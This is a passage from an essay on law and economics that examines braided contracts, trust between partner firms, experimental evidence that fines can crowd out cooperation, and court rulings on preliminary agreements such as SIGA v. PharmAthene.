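In the model above, a partner either notices cheating or misses it. A real partner can also mistake a failure for cheating. *Building Routines* (Chassang 2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010) analyzes how this affects a young relationship. Gilson and colleagues cite the paper in support of their own account.

One of his examples is a new plant manager and her maintenance team. In each period she decides whether to work with the team, which takes some of her resources. If she does, the team picks a repair. Some repairs take effort and succeed only part of the time. Others take no effort and never succeed, but make the team look busy. The manager can see which repair the team chose and whether the machine runs. At first she doesn't know which repairs can work, so if the machine stays broken, she can't tell whether the team was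 unlucky or idle.

She therefore has to respond to failure by withdrawing for a while, even though the team may have done its best. A real repair costs the team *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. An idle team saves *c* but gives up its chance of success, so it will work only if success leaves it at least *c*/*q* better off than failure. If *c* is 2 and *q* is 0.25, that difference has to be at least 8, and an honest team will still fail three times in four. Chassang proves that, at the start, cooperation always requires some risk of this wasteful punishment.

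Once a repair works, the manager knows that it is a real one. If it fails next month, she can see that the team did what it should have done, so she has no reason to punish anyone. The pair now have a routine, and it can survive bad luck that might have broken them up earlier. Gilson and colleagues want this result because it means that partners who know each other better can be more patient.

Chassang also finds that partners may stop trying new repairs, even if both know that a better one exists, because each untried repair makes them suspicious again. Which routine they settle into depends on what happened to work first, so two partnerships that began identically can permanently differ in performance. This is tolerable in a maintenance department, but it is awkward for the argument for braided contracts because joint invention consists largely of trying things that nobody has tried.

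A braided contract may help here. Chassang assumes that the players can't usefully describe an action until the team has taken it, but scientists who share a research plan can discuss an experiment beforehand, and a visitor who reads the raw data can often tell whether a failed experiment was a serious attempt. If so, the partners can forgive failures in new work as well as in familiar work. Gilson and colleagues have no data on how often this is true. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues studied informal agreements experimentally and concluded that high-performing ones may be hard to build.

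### When one partner waits for the other

Both firms become tied only if both invest, but each is tempted to let the other go first. Schwartz and Scott modelled this temptation in *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements* (2007), two years before Scott and his co-authors named the braided contract.

They study preliminary agreements, which are binding promises to invest, share information or negotiate in good faith toward a deal whose terms are still open. In their model, the parties have a project that could take several forms, and they don't know which would make the most money or whether any would be profitable. The parties agree on who will do which early tasks and when, but otherwise commit only to pursuing a profitable project. Investing early brings the returns forward and shows whether the project is worth pursuing.

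Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each firm promises to spend $3 million on tests this year. The project has an even chance of being worth $14 million, which the firms will split equally, and an even chance of being worth nothing. If both spend on time, each can expect to make $0.5 million. But one firm might hold back until the other's tests show whether the project is worth anything. If it isn't, the firm that waited has spent nothing. If it is, that firm still has to spend its $3 million, so the two bargain over the $11 million that would remain after that spending and get $5.5 million each. On average, the firm that waited makes $2.75 million and the firm that kept its promise loses $0.25 million, so a firm that expects its partner to wait won't sign.

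Delay also makes switching costs grow unevenly. The firm that invested on time has knowledge useful only in this partnership, while the other can still leave with little loss. This is a good argument for the dated tasks and quarterly reports in the drug contracts, because a missed date is easy to prove. Schwartz and Scott want courts to compensate the firm that kept its promise for the spending it can prove.

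They also checked the model against a large sample of appeal court decisions and found that parties seem to make such agreements and break them for the reasons in the model. This is broader evidence than Gilson and colleagues' handful of contracts. Still, a case reaches an appeal court only after a deal has collapsed and someone has thought it worth contesting, so the sample can't show how often partners do their share on time.

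### Locking in first

Firms could avoid the risky early rounds by tying themselves together from the first day. In the numerical example, an initial switching cost of 6 would make cooperation worthwhile immediately. Many Japanese and German companies long did something like this. Members of a Japanese *keiretsu*, a group of firms that work together over decades, hold shares in each other. German banks often owned stakes in networks of related companies and made them long-term loans. Since nobody could easily leave, everyone had good reason to make the relationship work. Admirers called such ties "beneficial constraints".

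Gilson and colleagues regard this as another form of braiding, in which the firms first make leaving very hard and then work out how to share information. They think it suits steady improvement of existing products. When technology changes unpredictably, though, a firm may need a partner from a field it has never dealt with, and committing permanently to a stranger is very risky.

Their main example of strain is Toyota and Denso, its chief supplier of electrical parts, which Toyota had spun off in 1949. By the late 1980s, Toyota had decided it needed its own expertise in electronics to monitor Denso's work properly. It also began developing equipment with Texas Instruments and other suppliers. The example supports the case for observation at least as much as the case against lock-in, since Toyota's complaint was that it understood too little of its partner's work.

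They also cite a doctoral study of Taiwanese computer-parts suppliers that had both American and Japanese customers. The suppliers preferred the American habit of building a relationship by solving problems together, because they learned faster that way. One chief executive thought that a supplier whose customer can't leave stops trying to improve: "when we are dealing with our family, we are more relaxed."

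The last example is an American joint venture between a manufacturer and a computer services firm. The two companies made a long-term commitment, and the venture became what one of its lawyers called a "haven for shirkers". Lazy employees applied because nobody there would notice them, and managers at both companies used it to get rid of colleagues who annoyed them with new ideas.

The evidence is anecdotal. The joint venture story comes from a single interview with that lawyer, and the *keiretsu* were also under pressure from falling share prices, changes in banking and cheaper suppliers. Gilson and colleagues call their own answer "necessarily speculative" and can't rule out culture as an explanation. They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn, because Japanese suppliers too built some of their trust step by step, proving themselves over a long period before they became permanent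 partners.

The Taiwanese executive's complaint could apply just as well to an old braided partnership. High switching costs make a firm reluctant to cheat, but also reluctant to punish a partner that does. After ten rounds of the numerical example, each firm would lose 24 by parting from the other. The model assumes that a firm leaves as soon as it notices cheating, but a firm facing that loss might tolerate a good deal of slack work or petty cheating before leaving.

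Gilson and colleagues recognize part of this problem, accepting that two firms that can't replace each other may fall into a game of chicken, in which each threatens to wreck the project unless it gets a larger share. They answer that by then each firm knows how its partner handles disputes, and that a firm that dislikes what it sees can leave early. That knowledge does help, but a right to leave early is of little use to a firm that discovers the problem late.

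### Unequal partners, portable knowledge and the last round

The theory works best if both firms are equally tied at every stage. Gilson and colleagues say that braided contracts achieve this, so that neither firm ever has the upper hand, but their own account of Apple and SCI suggests that the two firms were vulnerable at different times. SCI had bought a factory to serve Apple, so it was exposed as Apple's three-year promise to buy ran down. Apple became more exposed as the manufacturing process came to depend on SCI's know-how.

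Drug partnerships are even more lopsided. One compound may bring in most of a small laboratory's revenue but a negligible share of its partner's. The large firm may also lose little from a delay, because it has other drugs waiting for the same development staff. In the numerical example, if one firm's switching cost grows by only 0.5 a round, it has reason to behave from round 12, nine rounds after its partner. The rules that return an abandoned compound to the laboratory help correct the imbalance, but they do so as ordinary enforceable rights, not through shared knowledge.

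Switching costs also depend on whether a firm can use what it has learned with another partner. Experience running a joint research committee is useful with any partner, unlike knowledge of how a particular toxicologist argues. If half of the learning carries over, switching costs grow half as fast and cooperation holds from round 6. If all of it carries over, *S* stays at zero and cooperation never holds by itself.

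A slow start can still deter cheating when new partners are easy to find. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, study partnerships in which cooperation rises gradually, so a cheat who leaves has to start over with someone new. But two new partners may agree to skip the slow start, and if everyone does so, the deterrent disappears. Ghosh and Ray show that uncertainty about a partner's patience helps solve this problem, because it gives both sides their own reason to go slowly.

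The partner's secrets are portable too, and they add to the gain from cheating. If each round exposes secrets worth another 2, *D* grows as fast as *S*, and the initial gap of 6 never closes. This is an obvious worry for rival AI developers, since a technical finding shared to improve safety might also help a competitor build a better product.

Finally, projects end. If both firms know that round 12 is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Both can foresee this in round 11, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gilson and colleagues reply that the partnership can still hold because the firms need each other's work while the outcome is uncertain.

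The reply holds only if the project seems likely to go on. In round 5, a firm that loses its partner loses 14 if the project continues and nothing if it was about to end anyway. A firm that always expects to get caught will therefore behave only if it thinks the project has at least a 71 per cent chance of continuing. If the research is going badly, the chance may well be lower.

Once the research is over, Warner-Lambert no longer needs Ligand's help, so its switching costs stop mattering. The options and royalties agreed at the start settle who gets the money from a compound, but they don't stop a firm from misusing what it learned about its partner's other work. In the example, the legal sanction would again have to cover most or all of the 10. The five-year confidentiality duties in the Pharmacopeia contract are therefore important, because neither firm may then have any other way to deter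 misuse by its former partner.

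## Whether legal sanctions weaken trust

Legal sanctions can weaken trust or voluntary cooperation, an effect economists call crowding out. For example, a person who would have behaved well out of loyalty may stop doing so once someone threatens her with damages. The numerical example of switching costs left out this effect. If it is strong enough, the firms would have done better without the sanction.

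The objection that legal sanctions weaken trust matters because a braided contract is a legal document meant to produce trust. Gilson and colleagues admit that experiments have found plenty of evidence that law displaces trust and much less that it helps. Their answer depends on why law displaces trust, and they give two explanations.

### Why a penalty might backfire

One way penalties could weaken trust is by changing how each side interprets the other's conduct. A supplier who does good work even though her costs have risen looks generous if nothing forces her to. If the contract sets damages of $1 million for poor work, she may only be avoiding the damages. And if cutting corners would save her $2 million, she may feel entitled to do so and pay the damages. Demanding large damages may also make a party look like someone who doesn't return favours. Walking away from a partner who cheats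 causes less offence, because it happens only after the cheating.

The second explanation is that firms fear being held in breach. Contract law in Britain and America generally blames one party for a breach, and that party pays damages and may lose benefits it has already earned. Suppose a laboratory runs into trouble and needs three more months. Asking for the time is useful when the two firms trust each other, because the other firm can agree and expect a favour in return. Under a strict contract, the other firm's lawyers might treat the request as an admission that the laboratory won't perform, and declare a breach. So the laboratory keeps quiet, and neither firm learns how the other would have responded.

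Fear seems the more important explanation for companies, because even a firm that cared only about money would keep quiet. However, the experiments mostly concern how penalties change people's attitudes.

### Late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers picked six centres at random and had them charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres continued without a fine.

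Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to 16 while the fine lasted. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, but the average over the last four weeks was almost 19. At the other four centres, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gilson and colleagues present this as the loss of a norm, in which parents who had felt obliged to arrive on time came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that too, but they also offer an explanation that doesn't involve norms. The parents' contract had no term on lateness, so parents who were often late might have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once the centre announced a small fine, parents could infer that nothing worse was coming. They still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why they kept coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they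 can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

How the fine affected parents matters to anyone drafting a contract. If it destroyed their sense of obligation, firms should be wary of penalties in general. If it reassured them that they had nothing worse to fear, firms should mainly avoid small penalties that seem to replace larger ones. A braided contract keeps the larger penalty, because a firm that hides data can still lose its partner.

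Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents in January 2013 if they picked up their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused staff.

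The town made all these changes at once, so it is hard to tell which of them worked, and comparing two years in one town can't rule out other causes. Still, two firms negotiating a contract are more like the French parents, who helped write the rule, than the Israeli parents, who learned of it from a notice board.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) reports initial results from an online survey that described the Haifa situation to respondents. They expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral and social concerns about lateness didn't change in the way the norm explanation predicts.

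People may be bad at predicting their own lateness, so this is weaker evidence than a count of how often real parents arrive late. Still, backfiring now looks like a possible effect of a fine rather than the expected one.

### Half-enforced contracts

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested a situation closer to a business deal. In the experiment, 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard played a contract game for nine rounds, in most sessions with a new partner each round. The first player decides whether to deal. If she refuses, each player gets 50 cents. If she deals and the second player keeps his side of the bargain, each gets $1.50. If he cheats, a random draw stands in for a court and determines whether the contract is enforced. If it is, he gets $1.20 and she still gets $1.50. If it isn't, he gets $2.50 and she gets 20 cents.

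The experimenters varied the chance of enforcement in the first three rounds. The table shows the average payoffs under these rules and what the students did in the sessions where partners changed.

| Chance of enforcement | Second player's average gain if he cheats | First player's average gain if he cheats | Contracts offered | Share of those honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 | 41 of 81 | 51% |
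| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 | 78 of 84 | 32% |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 | 42 of 42 | 86% |

When the chance of enforcement is 90 per cent, the second player doesn't gain by cheating. At 10 per cent, the second player gains a lot by cheating, but the first player loses by dealing with a cheat, so she has to be careful whom she trusts. The results were worst at 50 per cent, where the second player still gains by cheating and the first player does better with a cheat than with no deal, so she has no reason to be choosy. With these payoffs, the same problem arises whenever the chance of enforcement is between about 23 and 77 per cent.

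From round 4 onward, everyone played with a 10 per cent chance of enforcement. Among students who kept changing partners, the share of contracts honoured rose from 41 per cent in round 4 to 77 per cent in round 9. Of the 69 second players, 33 switched from cheating to honesty, and none switched back. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement encourages honesty, because honest people get more contracts when others have to be careful.

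The paper's title slightly overstates the benefit of weak law. In round 9, 35 of the 69 first players still refused to deal, so only 38 per cent of pairs completed an honest deal. Under strong enforcement, 86 per cent had done so. Weak law made the deals people did make more honest, but many good deals were never made.

The last-round problem appeared in one small session that kept the same eight pairs together. In round 8, all eight pairs made a contract and kept it. In round 9, which they knew was the last, no first player would deal.

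The middle range, where enforcement is uncertain, is the main concern for a braided contract. Reporting duties are easy to enforce, but nobody can be sure how an arbitrator would apply a promise like the "all reasonable efforts" clause between Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers. If the game's results apply to real contracts, this kind of clause is the most likely to do harm, which is a good reason for courts not to enforce it.

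The game also gives some support to the rest of the theory. In Bohnet and colleagues' model, weak enforcement encourages honesty only if the first player can judge fairly well who is honest. Otherwise cheats win contracts too easily and honesty declines. Reports and laboratory visits should improve that judgement. The experiment studied how a legal regime changes trust, so it is not open to Gilson and colleagues' complaint that experimenters treat trust as something people bring with them.

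### Fines and bonuses for effort

Tying pay to effort can also backfire. In *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation?*, Fehr and Gächter compared contracts that relied on trust with contracts that added incentives. According to Gilson and colleagues, many people under trust alone paid more and worked harder than self-interest required. When a third party could impose a fine, both pay and effort fell, and the combined gains were smaller than without incentives.

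The players who offered the contracts preferred the incentives anyway, because they kept a larger share of the smaller total. Experienced firms may likewise keep signing a contract that works well only for the firm that drafts it, so their repeated use of it is not strong evidence that it works well overall.

*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) followed this up with eight related experiments on 500 students in Switzerland. One player, the employer, offers a wage and asks for a level of effort between 1 and 20, and the other, the worker, chooses how much effort to make. Each extra unit of effort costs the worker 7 points and earns the employer 35, so hard work creates a large gain to share, but a selfish worker would choose 1 whatever the wage. In some phases the employer could add a fine or bonus of up to 80 points, enough to make a selfish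 worker choose at most 12.

Among players who changed partners every round, average effort was 4.5 under trust alone and 6.3 with fines or bonuses. When the experimenters removed these incentives, effort fell to 1.8, while players who had never had incentives were still at 4.2.

Pairs who stayed together are a better model of business partners, and they worked much harder. But even they did worse after a phase of fines or bonuses, averaging 12.6 compared with 16.9 for pairs who had relied on trust throughout. This was largely because employers offered lower wages after that phase. Workers who made more than the minimum effort still rewarded a generous wage about as much as before, which suggests that a more trusting employer could have repaired some of the damage.

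When a fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, about three-quarters of workers' choices matched the request exactly, and almost none went beyond it. Most of the remaining choices were the minimum. Many employers in lasting pairs asked for more than their fine or bonus could enforce. This did little harm at the time. Employers who asked for the full 20 in this way got it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for pairs in the same phase without fines or bonuses.

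Whether the contract offered a bonus or threatened a fine made no consistent difference, although a threat is surely more insulting. Gilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Daniel Houser and colleagues, who concluded that sanctions failed because of incentives, not intentions. Both findings count against the idea that a penalty does harm by making the person who proposed it look untrustworthy.

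### When contracts help

Other experiments found that contracts and trust can support each other. Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), in *Order with Some Law*, varied how likely people were to deal with each other again and how much a contract cost. They found that enforcing the parts of an exchange that a contract could cover made people more likely to keep their word on the parts it couldn't. The effect was strongest when people were unlikely to deal with each other again. In a 2009 experiment that Gilson and colleagues also cite, Mary Rigdon found no evidence that trust alone was more efficient than rewards or punishments.

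The experiment by Lazzarini and colleagues is the closest of these to a braided contract, because the law covers part of the deal and leaves the rest to the parties. It also suggests that the law is most useful early on, when two firms don't yet know whether they will keep dealing with each other. But the contracts in the experiment enforced parts of the exchange itself, whereas process duties require the parties to share information about it.

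Lawsuits can also produce information, as the law professors Scott Baker and Albert Choi argue in *Crowding In*. They model two parties in a long relationship who can punish each other through the courts or through lost reputation. Going to court is expensive, but relying on reputation can lead people to stop trading with someone who did nothing wrong. When a court rules on whether one party used its "best efforts", the other can better judge whether that party is to blame.

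Suppose 100 projects fail, 80 through bad luck and 20 through cheating. If firms leave their partners after every failure, they break with 80 honest partners. If they leave only when a court finds fault, and the court judges four cases in five correctly, they break with 16 honest partners and 16 cheats, and stay with 4 cheats. That saves 64 honest partnerships, though the firms would have to pay for 100 lawsuits.

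Baker and Choi therefore recommend keeping legal sanctions low, to limit what parties spend on litigation, and relying on reputation for the rest of the enforcement. Unlike Gilson and colleagues, they see value in a court's ruling on a party's effort. For joint research, Gilson and colleagues probably have the better case, because reports and visits can supply much of the same information without a lawsuit.

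### Would a duty to share information do the same harm?

The day-care centres charged for lateness, and the laboratory experiments mostly attached rewards or penalties to effort or to keeping a bargain. Gilson and colleagues reply that low-powered enforcement does not penalize bad research. A joint committee should also make the parties less afraid to ask for changes, since it exists to discuss them.

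This answer is reasonable if courts punish only provable cheating, but some courts have gone further. It comes from the theory, and the experiments described here don't test it because none compares an enforceable duty to share information with voluntary sharing.

One reason to want such a test is that a scientist who volunteers an awkward result shows her partner that she can be trusted, whereas if the contract requires her to report it, her partner learns the result but much less about her. She could still show goodwill by sharing more than the contract requires, but the Swiss workers almost never did more than a binding incentive required. Two AI developers with a duty to exchange the results of ten listed safety tests might likewise share only those results, and not disclose an alarming result from an eleventh.

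An experiment could test this fairly easily. Pairs would work on a problem where honest effort often fails, and some pairs would have an enforceable duty to show each other certain records. The experimenters would compare how hard people in the two groups worked, how often they forgave a failure, and how much they shared beyond the required records. If people with the duty shared less beyond those records, process duties would also crowd out voluntary sharing.

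Even a good result would come from individuals rather than companies. The students in the contract game earned about $15 for 45 minutes, and each personally bore the consequences of cheating. In a company, the firm pays the damages, and the chemist who decides whether to mention a bad result may never have read the contract. That could protect her goodwill from a legal threat. But her goodwill could also suffer if the company's lawyers start checking what she is allowed to tell her partner.

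## What courts enforce and what damages they award

Gilson and colleagues' main example of low-powered enforcement is a dispute between the drug company Eli Lilly and a much smaller firm, Emisphere Technologies. Emisphere made "carriers", chemical compounds that may protect a protein drug from digestion so that patients can swallow it instead of injecting it. In *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Emisphere Technologies, Inc.*, the trial judge, Hamilton (2006), describes a partnership that began much as Pharmacopeia's did with Bristol-Myers Squibb. In February 1997 Lilly and Emisphere agreed to look for a carrier for parathyroid hormone, which treats osteoporosis. They settled the terms of an exclusive licence in advance, and Lilly paid $4 million to take up the licence in April 1998.

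### Lilly's secret projects

Emisphere disclosed a lot from the start. Eight days after signing, its scientists met Lilly's, named the most promising carriers and shared their test results, including studies in primates. By early May, Lilly's chemists had made several of the carriers with Emisphere's help. Emisphere's main asset was its knowledge of these compounds, and it had shared much of it a year before Lilly paid for the licence.

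According to Gilson and colleagues, Emisphere accused Lilly of starting secret projects in 2000 that used the carriers with other proteins, and accused Lilly's staff on the joint project of passing Emisphere's confidential information to the secret team. Emisphere seems to have discovered this only after working alongside Lilly for about three years, when an international patent application by Lilly became public in September 2003. The application covered a carrier for a protein that treats diabetes and obesity. A right to inspect the joint project is not much help when a different team does the cheating.

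In January 2006 Hamilton held that Lilly had broken the contracts and that Emisphere had the right to end them from August 2004. Lilly wanted the court to limit Emisphere to a suit for patent infringement. Hamilton refused because the firms had exchanged a great deal of information that patents might not protect. In his view, this kind of partnership implied a promise not to use the information outside the licensed work. According to Dailey (2007), Lilly breached the contract by using the carriers for other projects and by sharing knowledge of them with unauthorised researchers.

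### A light duty with a heavy penalty

Gilson and colleagues say the court had three choices. It could have refused to enforce the contract and left Emisphere to sue for patent infringement. They think that would probably have left Emisphere with nothing because Lilly had infringed no patents, although Emisphere later claimed it had. The court could also have held Lilly liable for failing to produce a successful carrier. It took the third choice, which was to punish Lilly only for misusing what Emisphere had shared.

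At trial, Emisphere argued that Lilly had misused its technology and that Emisphere could therefore leave the partnership. The ruling is good evidence that a court will punish a partner for taking what it was not given. It doesn't show that a judge would refuse to punish a poor result, because nobody seems to have asked for that.

The low-powered label fits the duty, which was only not to cheat, but the penalty was heavy. Lilly lost the licence it had paid for. Fredenburgh (2006) reported in *Tiny Biotech Wins Permanent Injunction Against Eli Lilly* that Emisphere also won a permanent injunction over the patent application in April 2006. Dailey explains that the injunction made Lilly hand over all its rights in the inventions in that application. Emisphere then took the search for an oral version of the hormone to Novartis, one of Lilly's competitors.

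Emisphere also wanted damages. Its chief executive told BioWorld that the judge had opened the way to "massive damages". Lilly settled in September 2007 for $18 million, as much as Emisphere's research budget for 2006. Gilson and colleagues say that the injured party in such cases can in principle recover only reliance damages, but this case doesn't support that claim, because the firms settled before the court awarded any damages.

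There is still a good argument for their label. A heavy penalty for secret projects shouldn't make an honest partner guarded, because a firm without such projects has nothing to fear from it. But that holds only if the firm knows what is prohibited. The 1997 agreement didn't limit how Lilly used or circulated the information internally, so Emisphere had to rely on the firms' other contracts and on a promise that the judge found to be implied. A cautious company might respond to such a ruling by keeping its scientists away from a partner's data altogether.

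### Other partners who went too far

Gilson and colleagues cite a similar case from 2004. Medinol made stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and Boston Scientific sold them in the United States. Medinol agreed to set up a second production line that Boston Scientific could run if supplies failed. Boston Scientific secretly set up a separate line of its own. The contract did not expressly forbid this, but the court found a breach because the firms had worked so closely together. The court took the secrecy as proof of bad faith and left damages for a later trial.

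The law firm Osler describes a case involving Merck and Pharmasset, which was developing treatments for hepatitis C. Pharmasset shared information with Merck under a confidentiality agreement so that Merck could decide whether to collaborate. In 2016 an American judge held that Merck had behaved so unfairly that it could not enforce its patents, and threw out the damages a jury had awarded it.

These cases suggest that courts readily rule against a partner who secretly uses what it received. But they are a skewed sample, because many such contracts require private arbitration of disputes. The Lilly case stayed in open court partly because Hamilton found that the party asking for arbitration had waited too long.

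In the remaining example, a firm withheld information. Computer makers can't design a new machine without knowing in advance how its processor will perform, so Intel gave its customers technical data and early samples. In 1998 Digital, Intergraph and Compaq complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, that Intel had cut them off to win disputes over patents. Under a 1999 settlement, Intel may not withhold this information, or threaten to, to gain an advantage in such a dispute. It may withhold the information for other lawful business reasons, and it need not supply firms that make competing processors.

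The Intel settlement is a weak parallel to the Lilly case, though Gilson and colleagues see the same principle in both because the FTC protected the exchange of information without forcing Intel into any particular deal. The FTC was restraining a dominant company under competition law, whether or not that company had promised its customers anything, and a settlement doesn't establish that Intel broke the law. Two rival AI developers would be in the position of the competing processor makers, to whom Intel owed nothing.

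### Agreements to keep negotiating

Lilly and Emisphere had a complete contract before they began work. Other partners start with important terms still open, and courts used to treat such agreements as too vague to enforce. In 1916, for example, New York's highest court refused to enforce a promise of "a fair share of the profits".

Judge Pierre Leval offered a middle course in 1987, in *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune*. If the parties have agreed on everything but plan to sign a more formal document, he reasoned, they must carry out the deal even if they never sign that document. If they have agreed on some major terms and left others open, they must negotiate the open terms in good faith. Lawyers call this second kind a Type II preliminary agreement. Neither party may walk out of the talks or insist on conditions that contradict what it has already accepted. But if they negotiate honestly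 and still can't agree, neither owes the other anything more. By 2007, Schwartz and Scott had counted at least thirteen states where courts had followed Leval's approach.

Gilson and colleagues welcome the new rule but think it directs judges to the wrong question. In their view, each firm does its share of the early work in exchange for an option to decide, once the results are in, whether it wants the deal. A court should therefore ask only whether each firm did the work it promised. If a court also asks whether a firm bargained fairly, they argue, then failing to agree must sometimes count as a breach, and the firm no longer has a real option.

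They find their preferred approach in a 2002 case between Swatch and a retailer, Matterhorn. Swatch gave Matterhorn exclusive rights to open watch shops at up to thirty possible sites. Matterhorn was to investigate the sites, and Swatch was to process its applications. Swatch took four months to consider an application for Vail, Colorado, then rejected it for improper reasons. The court awarded Matterhorn reliance damages for what it had spent investigating, but refused its claim for lost profits because "there is no guarantee that it would have opened a store".

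In another case from the same year, both sides behaved honestly. A urologist named Kandel moved his family from New York to Tennessee to join a practice, which promised to negotiate in good faith after a year over selling him a share. They negotiated but couldn't agree on how to value the stock, and the practice let him go. He lost his case, which was harsh, but the practice had kept its promise to negotiate.

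The court in *Tan v. Allwaste* (1997) reached the opposite result. Allwaste signed a letter of intent to buy a company called Geotrack, then discovered that Geotrack had not been paying its payroll taxes. It withdrew, even after Geotrack offered to lower the price. The judge sent the case to a jury because there was evidence that Allwaste's real reason for withdrawing was a decision to stop buying companies, not the unpaid taxes. He set no limit on the damages the jury could award.

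Gilson and colleagues object that Allwaste had already done its part by investigating Geotrack, and that a seller who hides one debt may be hiding other things. Both points are fair, but the letter obliged the parties to pursue the deal in good faith, and the judge had to give those words some meaning. Their stronger objection is that even an innocent firm has to pay for a trial, and it will settle for more if a jury could award the profits of the whole deal.

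For the same reason, they criticise Judge Richard Posner's remarks in *Venture Associates v. Zenith* (1996). Posner agreed that a seller can raise its price when the market rises, and acts in bad faith only if it does so to drive the buyer away. But he added that damages for breaking a promise to negotiate might occasionally equal those for breaking the final contract. The remark did not affect the result, but in 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court drew on his opinion when it adopted a rule allowing such damages.

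### The smallpox drug

By late 2005 SIGA Technologies, a small American company, was running out of money. It owned ST-246, an experimental smallpox drug, but had never brought a drug to market and needed about $16 million to finish this one. It turned to PharmAthene, another small company. Seitz (2015) wrote the majority opinion in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene*, the court's last ruling on the dispute that followed.

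The firms wanted to merge, but PharmAthene had backed out of an earlier merger, so SIGA insisted that they first agree on the outline of a licence. Under the two-page outline, PharmAthene would pay $6 million in licence fees, up to $10 million more as the drug reached certain milestones, and a royalty of 8 to 12 per cent of sales. A joint committee would oversee the research. Each page carried the words "Non Binding Terms".

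PharmAthene then lent SIGA $3 million. In both the loan agreement and the merger agreement, the firms promised that if the merger failed, they would negotiate a licence in good faith "in accordance with the terms" of the outline. This promise was binding, although the outline alone was not.

The day after the firms signed the merger agreement, SIGA learned that it had won a $5.4 million government grant. Its finance chief wrote to a colleague that it was "a damn shame we had to merge". Successful trials and another $16.5 million of public money followed. SIGA called off the merger in October 2006, as it was entitled to do once the deadline had passed. It then asked PharmAthene for $40 million to $45 million upfront and half the profits. Internally it valued the drug at between $3 billion and $5.6 billion. When PharmAthene insisted on the outline's terms, SIGA's lawyer replied that they had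 "nothing more to talk about", and PharmAthene sued.

In 2011 the trial judge found that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith and that the firms would otherwise have agreed on a licence. He thought PharmAthene's lost profits were too speculative to award as a lump sum, so he gave it a share of SIGA's future profits from the drug. In 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court sent the case back to him. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2013), the new rule lets a party recover expectation damages for a breach of the duty to negotiate if the two sides would have agreed but for the other's bad faith, and if the party can prove its damages with reasonable certainty.

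This time the judge calculated a lump sum. PharmAthene's expert had estimated the loss at $1.07 billion, and the judge accepted his method but changed several of his assumptions.

| Assumption | PharmAthene's expert | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 84% | 84% |
| Price of a course of treatment | $100 | $100 |
| First sales | 2008 | 2010 |
| Share of troops unable to take the vaccine, and so needing the drug | 10% | 5% |
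| Sales abroad | Equal to sales to the US emergency stockpile | None |
| Repeat orders as stocks expired | Every four years | None |
| Damages | $1.07 billion | $113 million |

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the $113 million award in December 2015. Justice Seitz explained that PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it would have made some profit, but could estimate the amount. Where SIGA's bad faith had caused the uncertainty, the trial judge could resolve doubts against SIGA. The trial judge had done so for research costs, which the firms would have known if they had signed a licence, but not for foreign sales, which would have been a guess even with a licence. In *Negotiation in Good Faith*, Richter, Simmons and Weinstein (2016) warned companies that the decision had made preliminary agreements riskier.

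Justice Karen Valihura dissented, noting that the same judge had called the lost profits speculative in 2011 and had since seen little new evidence except a government contract to buy the drug. New York's courts, which developed the doctrine, generally limit the injured party to its out-of-pocket costs. The $113 million calculation is also weak because it assumes the cheaper terms in the outline, although the judge had thought in 2011 that honest talks might well have produced a 50-50 split and payments of about $40 million. The majority answered that any deal would still have been broadly in line with the outline. That may be so, but $40 million is much more than the outline's $16 million.

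### What the award does to the theory

Gilson and colleagues argued that courts should never award expectation damages at this stage, and *Contract, Uncertainty and Innovation*, a 2011 sequel to their articles, criticized judges for failing to distinguish low-powered from high-powered enforcement. Delaware has now rejected their rule, but firms can still adopt it by contract. Lilly and Emisphere chose New York law for their contracts, and firms that want only reliance damages could do the same or write a limit into the contract.

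It is less clear whether they should want that. SIGA could expect to keep something like $113 million by refusing the licence, while PharmAthene had lent $3 million and paid for some negotiations. The majority thought reliance damages would have been no remedy at all. Informal enforcement was no better, because SIGA no longer needed a partner once it had the grants. Switching costs can't solve this last-round problem, and a large legal sanction may be the only solution.

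On a strict reading of the theory, PharmAthene might have recovered nothing, because a party to a braided contract has to do its share of the early work and SIGA had gone on developing the drug. That seems the wrong result when the firms had twice promised in writing to negotiate on terms they had already set out. Gilson and colleagues could reply, with some force, that this was a licence awaiting its details rather than a joint search. The drug already existed and had protected monkeys from disease, whereas partners who have not yet found a compound could hardly prove that they would have made any profit. But the Delaware rule covers any Type II agreement that the parties would have completed but for bad faith, regardless of that distinction.

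The rule also creates a problem for firms that follow the theory's advice to discourage secrecy by dividing the gains before the research begins. The judge could calculate lost profits because SIGA's outline included fees and royalties. The more precisely two firms settle the money in advance, the more easily a court can award expectation damages if one of them later refuses to complete the deal. Firms might respond by leaving prices out of their early agreements and bargaining over the discovery once they have made it. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

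### Proving that a partner shared too little

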